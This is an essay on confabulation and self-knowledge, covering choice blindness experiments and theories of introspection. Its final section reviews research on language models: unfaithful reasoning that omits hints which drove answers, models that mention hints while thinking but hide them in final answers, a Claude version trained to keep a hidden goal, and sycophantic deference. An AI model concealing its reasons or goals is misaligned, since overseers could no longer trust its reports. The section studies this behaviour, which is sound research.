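Rey's main argument comes from cases where people have little evidence about their attitudes to interpret. For example, someone lies awake with an ache in one leg and an advertising jingle in mind, and suddenly pictures an argument with a neighbour. The picture would fit resentment of the neighbour, shame about their own remarks, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary. Yet the person seems to know at once which attitude they have. Rey doubts that images and sensations could provide enough evidence for them to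 tell.

Carruthers points out that we can hear a friend's fear or doubt over the telephone without seeing what the friend is doing. Someone lying awake also has inner speech, feelings and slight facial movements to go on. The image may also present the neighbour's behaviour as wrong, much as we see an object as a car. Nobody has shown that people judge their own attitudes reliably in these situations, since they forget most such thoughts almost at once. Carruthers compares the tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden that vanish whenever anyone looks.

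The comparison is fair as long as Rey cannot say what would make people attend to their tags. But Carruthers has not shown that the images and feelings are sufficient either. He can argue that his theory is simpler because it has one mechanism instead of two, but only if that mechanism can explain everything the two are meant to explain.

ISA theory allows that people can use their own inner speech and images as evidence about themselves. It therefore does not help Rey to show that people know themselves better than observers do, as the people choosing homes did in Morris and colleagues' study. A better test would give the observers as much of that evidence as possible. MacCoun's recordings of students, some of them thinking aloud, provided some of it, but spoken words leave out much of what a person feels and imagines. If people remained far more accurate than observers who had nearly all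 of their evidence, that would count strongly against ISA theory.

### Intentions and the two hands

Carruthers thinks people can be wrong even about having just decided to lift a finger, although intentions may be easier to know directly than beliefs. In a 1992 experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, participants heard a click and lifted whichever index finger they liked. The click came from a magnet that stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement on one side, and people tended to lift the finger on the opposite side. According to Carruthers, they said each time that they had been aware of choosing that finger.

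Peters checked the original paper and found no record of anyone saying this. The paper reports only that 80 per cent of participants were unaware that the magnet had affected their responses. Like the shoppers who were unaware of the effect of position, they didn't know about a cause. Peters adds that the stimulation might have produced a real urge, which people then felt. In a 1991 study, weak electrical stimulation of a nearby area made patients report an urge to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation made that part move. If the magnet did something similar, people who said they had wanted to lift the finger would have been right.

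Peters also describes two disorders in which people act without meaning to. At dinner, one woman's anarchic hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and grabbed her brother's ice cream, to her dismay. She knew the hand was hers but did not invent an intention to explain what it did. Patients with utilization behaviour also respond automatically to things around them. One might start brushing his teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is in front of him. Unlike her, these patients see nothing odd in what they do, and may explain it by saying, "I thought you wanted me to do that."

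If we know our intentions only through the mindreading faculty, the explanation for this difference might be that the faculty works in people with an anarchic hand, who can tell that the movements do not fit with anything they want, and is damaged in people with utilization behaviour. But one patient had both disorders at once, and was troubled by the left hand's actions but not the right hand's. A single faculty cannot be both working and broken, so Peters concludes that interpretation is not our only way of knowing our intentions.

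This conclusion is premature, because a working faculty could judge one hand correctly and the other incorrectly if the signals from the second were misleading. Peters considers this kind of explanation less plausible because there is evidence that utilization behaviour involves damage to mindreading itself, but that evidence comes from other patients. Peters also allows that some simpler mechanism for monitoring movement might account for both disorders. The patient with both disorders is a puzzle for ISA theory, but Carruthers could explain the case in more than one way.

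### Looking at the world instead of the mind

So far, direct access has meant detecting something inside the mind. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that we often find out what we believe by thinking about the world. For example, someone can find out whether she believes that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua by considering whether it is. Moran and Byrne have each developed this idea. Philosophers call it transparency because we seem to look through the question about our minds to a question about the world.

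Byrne expresses the method as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. You can follow the rule only if you take p to be true, and in that case you do believe p. For example, if you take it to be raining in Lima and conclude that you believe it is, your conclusion about yourself is true even if Lima is dry. The rule therefore works even though most facts are ones you have never heard of, and rain in Lima is no evidence that you believe it is raining there. The method works only for your own beliefs, since thinking about the weather will not tell you what your brother believes. So it gives you privileged access without an inner detector or evidence about your behaviour.

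Carruthers accepts part of this. Fernández had asked what evidence we could be interpreting when we know that we believe there are no clowns on Jupiter. Carruthers answers that we search our memory for whether there are any and state the answer we find. On his view, the statement comes directly from the belief, but we learn that we have the belief only when we hear the statement, aloud or inwardly, because making a statement is an action, not a piece of knowledge.

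Byrne's rule suggests how the knowledge could come first. A person would go from "there are no clowns on Jupiter" to "I believe that there are no clowns on Jupiter" without hearing anything in between. Carruthers can reasonably ask for evidence that this happens, but the confabulation studies provide no evidence against it, because people end up with the same answer on either view.

Another of Fernández's examples is harder for both theories. I know that I have no opinion about whether the number of stars is even. Thinking about the stars gives me no answer from which I could infer what I believe, and I don't hear myself assert that the number is even or that it is odd. I may hear myself think "who knows?" or notice that nothing comes to mind, but both theories still need to explain how I get from there to knowing that I have no opinion.

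The transparency view also suggests another reading of the tuition essays. To find out what she thinks of the tuition rise, a student considers the rise itself, with her own arguments for it fresh in her mind. If those arguments now seem better to her, she reports less opposition, and she is right about her present view. This method would mislead her only if reconsidering the question did not change what she believed.

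Carruthers now argues that this often happens. In *Belief and Knowledge*, which summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he considers a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. Carruthers thinks that in many such cases she has formed an intention to think and act from then on as if the defendant were guilty, though we would normally say that she has formed a belief. Later she may remember making up her mind and conclude that she believes he is guilty, even though she may not actually believe it.

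If this is right, the juror could follow Evans's method perfectly and still be wrong about what she believes. Moran could reply that someone who has weighed the evidence, reached a verdict and means to reason from it has done all a person can do to believe something. Carruthers has resisted such replies for some time. In *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013), he criticised theories that do not separate having a belief from knowing that one has it. In *Which actions?*, a companion piece to *Belief and Knowledge*, he says that philosophers cannot settle such questions by introspection or intuitions about imaginary cases. But experiments cannot show that the juror lacks the belief until we know what else she would have to do to have it.

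## Was there a definite attitude to misreport?

A report of an attitude is false only if there was a fact about the attitude that it misstated. The people who defended a face they had not chosen may no longer have had the preference they showed a moment earlier, in which case they were not mistaken about what they preferred.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, imagine a shopper called Helena, who tries on a blue dress and a grey one and chooses the blue because it is brighter. The shop assistant puts the grey dress in her bag by mistake. At home, Helena believes she chose the grey dress and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant than the blue one. She is wrong about which dress she chose, but whether she is also wrong about which one she now prefers depends on what has happened to her preference.

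She may still prefer the blue dress, and would take it if she saw the two side by side again. In that case she has a settled attitude and misreports it. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call this "choice error".

Or she may never have had much of a preference. She needed a dress, and the brightness of the blue one briefly swayed her. If she now says she prefers the grey, she is wrong, but she has not overlooked a hidden preference for the blue. She should have said she didn't mind. If she leaned slightly one way and then the other, there may be no definite answer to whether she had a preference, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

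Finally, she may have come to prefer the grey dress because she believed she had chosen it, or because she found something to say in its favour. In that case, she is right about her present preference and wrong only in thinking she had it in the shop. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call this "choice change" and think it better explains at least some choice blindness results. Neither of their two labels covers a person with no real preference, although they grant that people probably have no existing attitude to the strangers' faces before the experiments.

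Helena's later choices would help distinguish these possibilities. We would expect her to go back to the blue dress if she preferred it all along, and to stay with the grey if she has changed her mind. If she has no preference, she could choose either.

### Choosing again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to choose one woman's face from each of 15 pairs. People explained six of their choices, but for three of these the experimenter had secretly handed them the card they had not chosen. They also rated both faces in each of the six pairs. Then they chose again from all 15 pairs, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

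People chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time after an ordinary choice, but only 57 per cent of the time after a swap, even counting the swaps they had noticed. In the final ratings, they scored the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a ten-point scale after an ordinary choice, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap. The experimenters assigned the swaps to pairs at random, so weak preferences cannot explain why people were less consistent after a swap.

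But after the 80 swaps that people missed, they chose the face they had been handed only about 45 times in the second round, and their original choice about 35 times. By the end, they rated the two faces almost equally on average. This could mean that about half of them had changed their minds and the rest had not, or that most of them no longer cared much either way.

The 93 per cent consistency after ordinary choices is some evidence that participants cared which option they chose. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because explaining a choice may strengthen a slight preference, and people may also remember what they chose and repeat it.

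Seeing a face for longer can make it seem more attractive, so Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 new people. Half did the card task without the ratings. The others spent ten seconds looking at either the chosen or the rejected face, knowing which it was. A swap lowered consistency from 83 to 62 per cent, while looking at the rejected face lowered it from 88 to 78 per cent. Johansson and colleagues conclude that longer viewing cannot explain the whole effect. They are probably right, given the large effect in the first experiment, but each percentage is based on only 60 choices, and chance could easily explain why one fall was 21 points and the other 10.

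People may come to like something more because they believe they chose it, even if they made no choice. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tali Sharot's group told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. Only nonsense symbols appeared. People rated the destination they had supposedly picked more highly afterwards, and a follow-up study found some changes of this kind up to three years later.

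### Political opinions a week later

Political opinions should be harder to shift than preferences among strangers' faces. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested 140 people and then repeated the experiment with 232 more. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, for example that all schoolchildren should get free help with homework. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, after moving two of them across the midpoint of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each proposal and stated the answer shown, while the rest also explained that answer. All participants could change the answers they were shown, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. Everyone answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

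The table gives the average movement towards the false answer on a 100-point scale, calculated from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| Altered answers | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted without explanation | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected and explained | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected without explanation | 3.0 | 1.5 |

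Soon after accepting an altered answer, people gave an answer on the false side of the scale about 70 per cent of the time. A week later they did so 41 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures after a week were 12 and 17 per cent. So the change often lasted, but more than half the time people were back on their original side a week later. An earlier study of faces by Taya and colleagues, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, found a change in preference at first but none after a week.

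The table exaggerates the effect of the false answers, because people tended to correct changes to answers they had felt confident about and accept the others. A fairer measure includes every altered answer, corrected or not. Compared with unaltered answers, these moved by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. The tablet did cause this change, though it was modest.

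The evidence that explaining an answer strengthens the change is weaker. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes confabulated reasoning as an important part of the process. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, so they may have cared least about those they left uncorrected. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about three points, which could be chance. People who spoke for longer in support of a false answer also did not move further towards it. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett cite the study as evidence that attitudes last longer the more reasons people give, but the results do not support the claim that giving more reasons has a greater effect.

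Some people probably changed their opinions, because if everyone had kept the old opinion and merely misread the tablet, the later answers should have matched the original ones. But the answers on the paper surveys are also self-reports. A man who remembered telling the experimenter that he opposed free homework help might say so again a week later while still favouring it. Nobody checked how participants voted or what they campaigned for, which would have been better evidence of what they believed.

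### Improvising an opinion

The psychologist Nick Chater, who worked on the study of repeated choices between faces, draws the most radical conclusion from findings like these. In his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that we have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to consult, and that when somebody asks what we think, we improvise an answer, guided by what we have thought and done before. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) begin *Preference change through choice* with an Eddie Izzard sketch in which the Spanish Inquisition offers heretics "cake or death". They present this as one of the last choices for which we can safely assume that people have a stable preference.

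If Chater is right, someone who says she opposes higher tuition fees cannot be misdescribing a stored opinion, because she has none. She can still be wrong about what she said last week and about why she says what she says now. Confabulation would then be common in explanations and much rarer in reports of attitudes, but only because people would have so little to get wrong when reporting their attitudes.

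Defenders of stable preferences could answer that people who accept a false answer are exceptions who had no opinion. Johansson and colleagues reply that, given how often people missed the reversals in the Lund group's moral survey, this would leave half of Sweden without views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That may be less absurd than they suggest, since Strandberg and colleagues cite several decades of research by political scientists who think people make up many survey answers on the spot. The defenders would find it harder to explain why people in the moral survey missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had marked the strongest possible agreement or disagreement.

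Chater has to explain why people are as consistent as they are. On average, answers that had not been altered on the tablet hardly changed in a week. Chater can say that people follow their own precedents, much as a judge follows earlier rulings. But many philosophers take a belief to be a lasting tendency to think and act in certain ways, which does not require sentences stored in the head. On their definition, a woman who gives the same answer every time, argues for it and votes accordingly has a belief. To answer these philosophers, Chater would need to show that people lack such tendencies. Strandberg's participants corrected half of the altered answers, which Chater cannot explain by saying that people accept whatever a tablet shows them.

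Carruthers agrees with Chater that we interpret ourselves, but thinks these interpretations can be right or wrong about our attitudes. On his ISA theory, a person takes the card in her hand as evidence that she chose that face, and concludes that she prefers it. This fits the 2013 results well. Johansson and colleagues themselves think that people inferred their preferences from what they believed they had chosen, partly because their eye-tracking study had found no sign of discomfort in people's pupils. The Tübingen team's results, however, point the other way.

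Carruthers, however, needs a case where the old attitude survives while the person reports a different one. His best candidates are the people who praised the face they had been handed and then, minutes later, went back to their original choice. They may have preferred the original face throughout. But they may also have been close to indifferent and picked it by chance, and any who had changed their minds could have changed them back when they saw the two faces together. If the new preference was real when they expressed it, they interpreted themselves correctly, and the swap doesn't show that they were mistaken about a current attitude.

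### Becoming the author of a choice

Bortolotti draws a more hopeful lesson in a blog post, *Authoring choices and constructing the self*. She suggests that people who invent a reason for choosing a pair of stockings can come to author that choice. They know the choice is theirs from what they take to be their best reason for it, without having to infer this from their behaviour. Even if the reason is false and had nothing to do with the original choice, giving it connects the choice with their other attitudes and lets them reconsider the choice if the reason turns out to be bad.

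Bortolotti also thinks that invented reasons can help people see themselves as competent and coherent, and that such people persist longer and use information better. She draws partly on research on dementia, where confabulating can help patients keep a coherent picture of themselves and go on talking to others. This research does not settle whether a shopper gains anything similar by praising a knit.

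Her account makes good sense of someone who forms an opinion by arguing for it, but it is hard to say why that person is the opinion's author when an experimenter chose it. In Strandberg's study, the tablet moved the participant's mark, and she then argued for the opinion it now showed. If the mark had not moved, she would probably have argued just as sincerely for the opposite view. The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett quote, accepts that people's preferences change in choice blindness experiments but says that their reasons follow those preferences blindly. Such a person has an attitude and may know she has it, but her reasons did not determine which attitude it would be.

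Giving reasons also does not always produce a lasting attitude. When Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft asked people to list reasons why their romantic relationships were going well or badly, the participants' opinions of the relationships shifted. Wilson's group had found in an earlier study that people who analysed their reasons predicted the future of their relationships less well than those who did not. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that giving reasons strengthens a preference when a person had none before and little is at stake. Most people in a relationship already have feelings about it, and the reasons that come to mind most easily may not reflect those feelings.

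Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also support choice change by arguing that we should take sincere reports at face value unless we have good reason to doubt them. An earlier report of the opposite preference is not enough, since people change their minds. This rule is sensible for conversation, but in these experiments we know that somebody misled the speaker about her own choice just before she spoke, which is a fairly good reason for doubt.

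### Living up to one's words

*Does confabulation pose a threat to first-person authority?* sets out the sceptical argument of Scaife's *A Problem for Self-Knowledge* (2014). On this account, people sometimes produce false information about their own decision-making, and they cannot reliably tell it from true information from the first-person perspective alone. So if this perspective is their only evidence, they can never be certain that their self-knowledge is accurate. Scaife thinks this is more troubling than the traditional worry that we might be brains in vats, because we have evidence that people do confabulate.

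The argument supports only the conclusion that self-knowledge is not certain. We also misremember things without noticing, yet most of us know what we had for breakfast. To show that self-knowledge is unreliable, Scaife would need to say how often people go wrong outside the laboratory, which the studies were not designed to measure. The first premise also concerns how people reach their decisions, not which attitudes they have.

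Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin, who wrote the reply to Scaife, base authority on acting in line with what we say about ourselves. Their paper *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) gives the example of a parent who concludes, after honest reflection, that children matter more than promotion, but keeps working late. After a while the other parent stops listening. More reflection will not help, because the first parent has to find out what keeps them at the office and do something about it. Moran, who bases authority on making up one's mind, would count such measures as managing oneself from outside, but Strijbos and de Bruin think they are part of taking responsibility for what one says.

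Strijbos and de Bruin apply this to a woman called Josephine in the stocking study, who chose the pair on the far right and said she liked its knit. Since then, she has bought stockings with that knit and recommended them to her friends. They think she has earned the right to be believed when she now says that she likes the knit, but they do not grant her authority over her original explanation, which may have been false. She could also have accepted the experimenters' explanation and said next time that position had probably influenced her. Other people can help by pointing out when someone's words and actions don't match.

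This explains why we go on trusting people who are sometimes wrong about themselves, but it does not answer Scaife's question, which is whether a report was true when the person made it. Josephine's later shopping cannot make it true. The view also has an awkward consequence for the political study. A participant who accepted the tablet's answer, defended it and voted accordingly would earn authority over the opinion because the deception had worked. Strijbos and de Bruin can reply that the opinion is now hers, wherever it came from. If so, a person can have authority over an attitude and still be badly wrong about its history.

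### What a thought is about

Terence Horgan and George Graham hold that introspection shows our thoughts to have definite content, meaning that there is a fact about exactly what each thought is about. This claim has little to do with reasons or preferences. It answers a puzzle raised by W. V. Quine. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and because the two are always present together, the speaker's behavior may not settle which. Some philosophers conclude that there is no fact about which is meant, even in our own thoughts. Horgan and Graham reply that when I think about a rabbit, I can tell that I am not thinking about its parts.

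People can be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, even when they find it obvious that they know, and still be right about what they are thinking. These studies therefore do not undermine this reply. The stocking, word-pair and split-brain studies concerned why people had responded as they did. Strandberg's tablet moved a person's answer from one side of the scale to the other, but the proposal stayed the same, and nobody suggested that participants had misunderstood it.

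The card trick comes closest. The participant who chose a blonde was looking at a photograph of a different woman when she said she had picked someone with dark hair. Philosophers of language disagree about whether, in such a case, the thought "the woman I chose has dark hair" is about the woman in the photograph or the blonde. But the difficulty arises from her false belief about the cards, and nobody expects introspection to reveal that cards were switched. The researchers also did not ask what she was thinking about, and they had no measure of the content of her thought to compare with an answer.

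A study that tested reports of content would have to change what people were thinking about without their knowledge and then ask them what they were thinking. Researchers could play people the sentence "She walked to the bank" with a faint cue about rivers or money, and compare what they said they had in mind with another measure of how they had understood it. Errors in these reports would be a problem for the view that we always know what we are thinking. They would not bear on Quine's puzzle, because someone thinking about a rabbit and someone thinking about undetached rabbit parts would respond to every cue in the same way.

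Confabulation therefore gives little support to philosophers who call definite content an illusion. They may even need some content to be definite to use the studies at all, since an explanation can be false only if it means one thing rather than another. But they need very little, since "I chose her for her dark hair" is false if the woman is blonde, whether the speaker means hair or undetached parts of hair.

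Chater's view would not help them much either. Someone with no settled preference between two dresses can still have a definite thought, such as that the grey one is more elegant. It can be clear what an attitude is about even if the attitude is weak, short-lived or made up on the spot. Carruthers's ISA theory is more of a threat to Horgan and Graham, because if we know our thoughts only by interpreting inner speech and images, those thoughts may seem definite only because we have settled on one interpretation. But this objection is only as strong as the case for ISA theory, and the confabulation studies give that theory limited support.

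The studies do not support the claim that our thoughts evidently have definite content. Nisbett and Wilson assumed, without testing it, that people know much of what is in their minds. And people who confabulate often feel that they simply know the answer, so that feeling alone is not a good enough reason to believe that one's thoughts are definite. Horgan and Graham need to explain why the feeling should be more trustworthy about what a thought is about than about why someone had it. They could say that a thought's content is present in the thought itself, whereas its causes are not. A philosopher who doubts that thoughts have definite content will not accept that explanation, and no experiment on confabulation gives either side a reason to change its view.

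## Do AI systems misreport their reasons in the same way?

Chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. If someone asks a chatbot why it recommended a film, it will answer fluently, often as a person would. The explanation is called faithful if it matches what actually produced the recommendation. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the model believes its answer, so researchers can test it without deciding whether models have beliefs.

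### A hint in the question

In the standard test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that points to option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer but the written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint.

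Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study had the same steps. The cue corresponds to "ocean–moon", the extra answers of C to the extra answers of "Tide", and the explanations that leave out the cue to the students' explanations about mothers and boxes. But students can't unlearn a word pair, whereas researchers can ask the same model both versions of a question, because it keeps no memory of the first when it answers the second. This lets them come much closer to identifying which individual answers the cue changed. They still can't be certain, because models usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway.

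The explanations also come at a different time. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had responded, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like thinking aloud. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Self-Interpretability* that these tests typically check what a model mentions unprompted, not what it could report if asked. The shoppers didn't mention position, and they denied its influence when interviewers asked about it.

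The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed models example questions whose correct answer always came first, and the models then followed this pattern. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that the models' reasoning did not acknowledge such influences. The result resembles the stocking study, where position was also the hidden cause. However, the examples gave the models some evidence that the first option was right, whereas nothing about a row of stockings suggests that the best pair is on the right. A person who spotted the pattern in the examples might sensibly rely on it, and position would then be a motivating reason that she had failed to mention.

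In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had driven their answers. For some kinds of hint, only 25 per cent of the explanations were faithful.

Newer figures are higher but depend heavily on the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models from several developers and scored the same explanations with two methods, which rated 82.6 and 69.7 per cent of them as faithful. For sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A difference between two studies may therefore reflect the scoring and not the models. In all the model families, explanations acknowledged social-pressure hints less often than rule-breaking hints. Perhaps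 the models have seen few examples of such admissions, because people seldom write "I gave that answer because you seemed to want it".

### Not knowing and not telling

A reasoning model produces two texts, its thinking and its final answer. *Lie to Me* found three models that regularly mentioned the hint in their thinking but almost never in their final answers.

| Model | Thinking that mentions the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
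|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These answers differ from P.S.'s story about the chicken shed because the models had already written about the hint when they composed them. The snow scene never reached the hemisphere that controlled P.S.'s speech. The models are more like the Tübingen participants who noticed that they had the wrong picture but still gave reasons for choosing it. Even so, a model that omits the hint may not be trying to mislead, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out much else too.

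To conceal something, a system must have the relevant information and withhold it so that somebody will not find out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. The distinction between concealment and confabulation matters in practice because a system that conceals its reasons has accurate information to report, while one that confabulates may not.

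Sometimes a model that seems to be concealing a choice has not made one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) instructed a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. At the point of choosing, every run had exactly the same text and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have chosen different options in different runs. Yet its later answers were spread across all ten options, so they could not all have been reports of an earlier choice. When the researchers instead wrote a particular secret choice into the text, the model gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the time.

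Once a model had named an option, it kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanations fitted it. If the model then claimed to have had the option in mind all along, it would be wrong about the past without hiding anything. Chater's view that people improvise their preferences and then follow their own precedents describes these models rather well. The experiment does not show that models cannot keep a secret choice, and a reasoning model could presumably write one down in its thinking.

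### Carrying the one

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network approximated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

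Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson likewise thought that people explain themselves with theories they share with those around them. However, "How did you get 95?" is ambiguous, as "why?" was for the shoppers. Someone who asks it often wants to see that 95 is right, and carrying the 1 shows that.

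Some other explanations in the same research were faithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched an intermediate step that the researchers found inside the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported doing a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of misreporting than the addition pathways, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, even for short questions, and may have missed it.

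### Words in a model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran in 2025 that resembles a choice blindness study. A model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

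Lindsey then also changed the model's internal activity, adding the pattern that represents "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and made up reasons why it had come to mind. In the bread example it withdrew its reason as too strange, but in another example it stood by one. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right pattern only after the forced reply, did not have the same effect.

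The model normally rejected a word it had not chosen, unlike most people in the card trick, who accepted a face they had not chosen. To make the model accept the word, Lindsey had to alter the internal traces of what it had been about to say. The equivalent in the card trick would be planting a false memory along with the wrong card. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier internal activity and not only on rereading the conversation. But the model had an easier task, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence, while both faces were plausible choices. Lindsey also mentioned the possibility of an accident when questioning the model, while Johansson and colleagues at first asked only for reasons.

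In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people and models with more similar materials. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants detected only 9 per cent of these swaps, though 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of what was going on. Fifteen language models also chose between answers, and Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

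Unlike participants in the card trick, the models had a written record of their earlier choices and reasons in front of them. When Wu had them state only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by superficially matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. But DeepSeek-R1 still had its choice on record and could have corrected the mistake, so it may simply have deferred to the experimenter. In another condition, Wu described the choices correctly but pressed the models to change them, and the median model did so 91 per cent of the time.

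Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their processing and asked them to report whether they detected one. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could succeed by registering only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. The two models that had most clearly reproduced Claude's pattern often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an answer option, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude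 model that Lindsey used, which may do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detect an injected concept but give it the wrong name, typically a common word.

The evidence is better that some reports depend on internal activity in some way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and the reports changed accordingly. But when a model correctly reports "bread", it identifies what is active inside it and doesn't explain why it gave an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction for tools that put a model's internal activity into words, and compares it with Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process.

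### Macbeth buys a flat

The most detailed evidence that models can report what drives their choices comes from Plunkett and colleagues, including Adam Morris, who led the study of choices between homes. They used a task similar to the one in that study. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

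Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and +40 for floor area, and ignore the other attributes. A flat that scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.7 for area totals −80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.7 = −44. A flat that scores 0.2 and 0.3 totals −80 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3 = −4, so Macbeth takes the small flat with the low ceiling, a choice nobody could predict from what buyers usually want.

Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the random weights behind those choices. The models learned to choose as the characters did. Weights estimated from the models' new choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the characters' weights. When asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, the models gave reports that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices.

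Further training made the reports more accurate. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not specified, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the 0.80 that people achieved for homes. The comparison is loose because those people had not been trained to report their weights and had to keep track of nine attributes instead of five.

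### An outside observer for a model

Two of the controls partly serve as an observer test. Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences. Like the observers in the job-applicant experiment, these models had only general knowledge, and their answers correlated with the weights at just 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers also asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

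Morris and colleagues' paid observers saw the choices and still did worse than the people who had made them. The trained models have not passed a test that hard. They did better than an outsider who knew nothing about Macbeth's tastes, but an outsider who had seen the choices might have done better still. As Singh and colleagues point out, anyone who can collect a model's choices can estimate the weights from them, which is how the researchers measured the weights. Comparing a model's reports with such an estimate would be unfair, as it would be for people, because Morris and colleagues measured human weights in the same way. A fairer comparison would be with another language model that had studied the choices.

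Binder and colleagues ran a contest of this kind, but about behaviour rather than reasons. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second on records of what the first had done. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. It could have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer, much as you might find out whether you would laugh at a joke by telling it to yourself. Another model can't use this method to predict the first, but the method doesn't reveal why the first model answers as it does.

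Other comparisons found no advantage. When Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another case, a model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), it relied on surface cues that any reader could use. This is pure self-interpretation, since the model judged itself by its own prose. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) would therefore credit a model with introspection only if its reports are more reliable than what an outsider could work out with no more computation.

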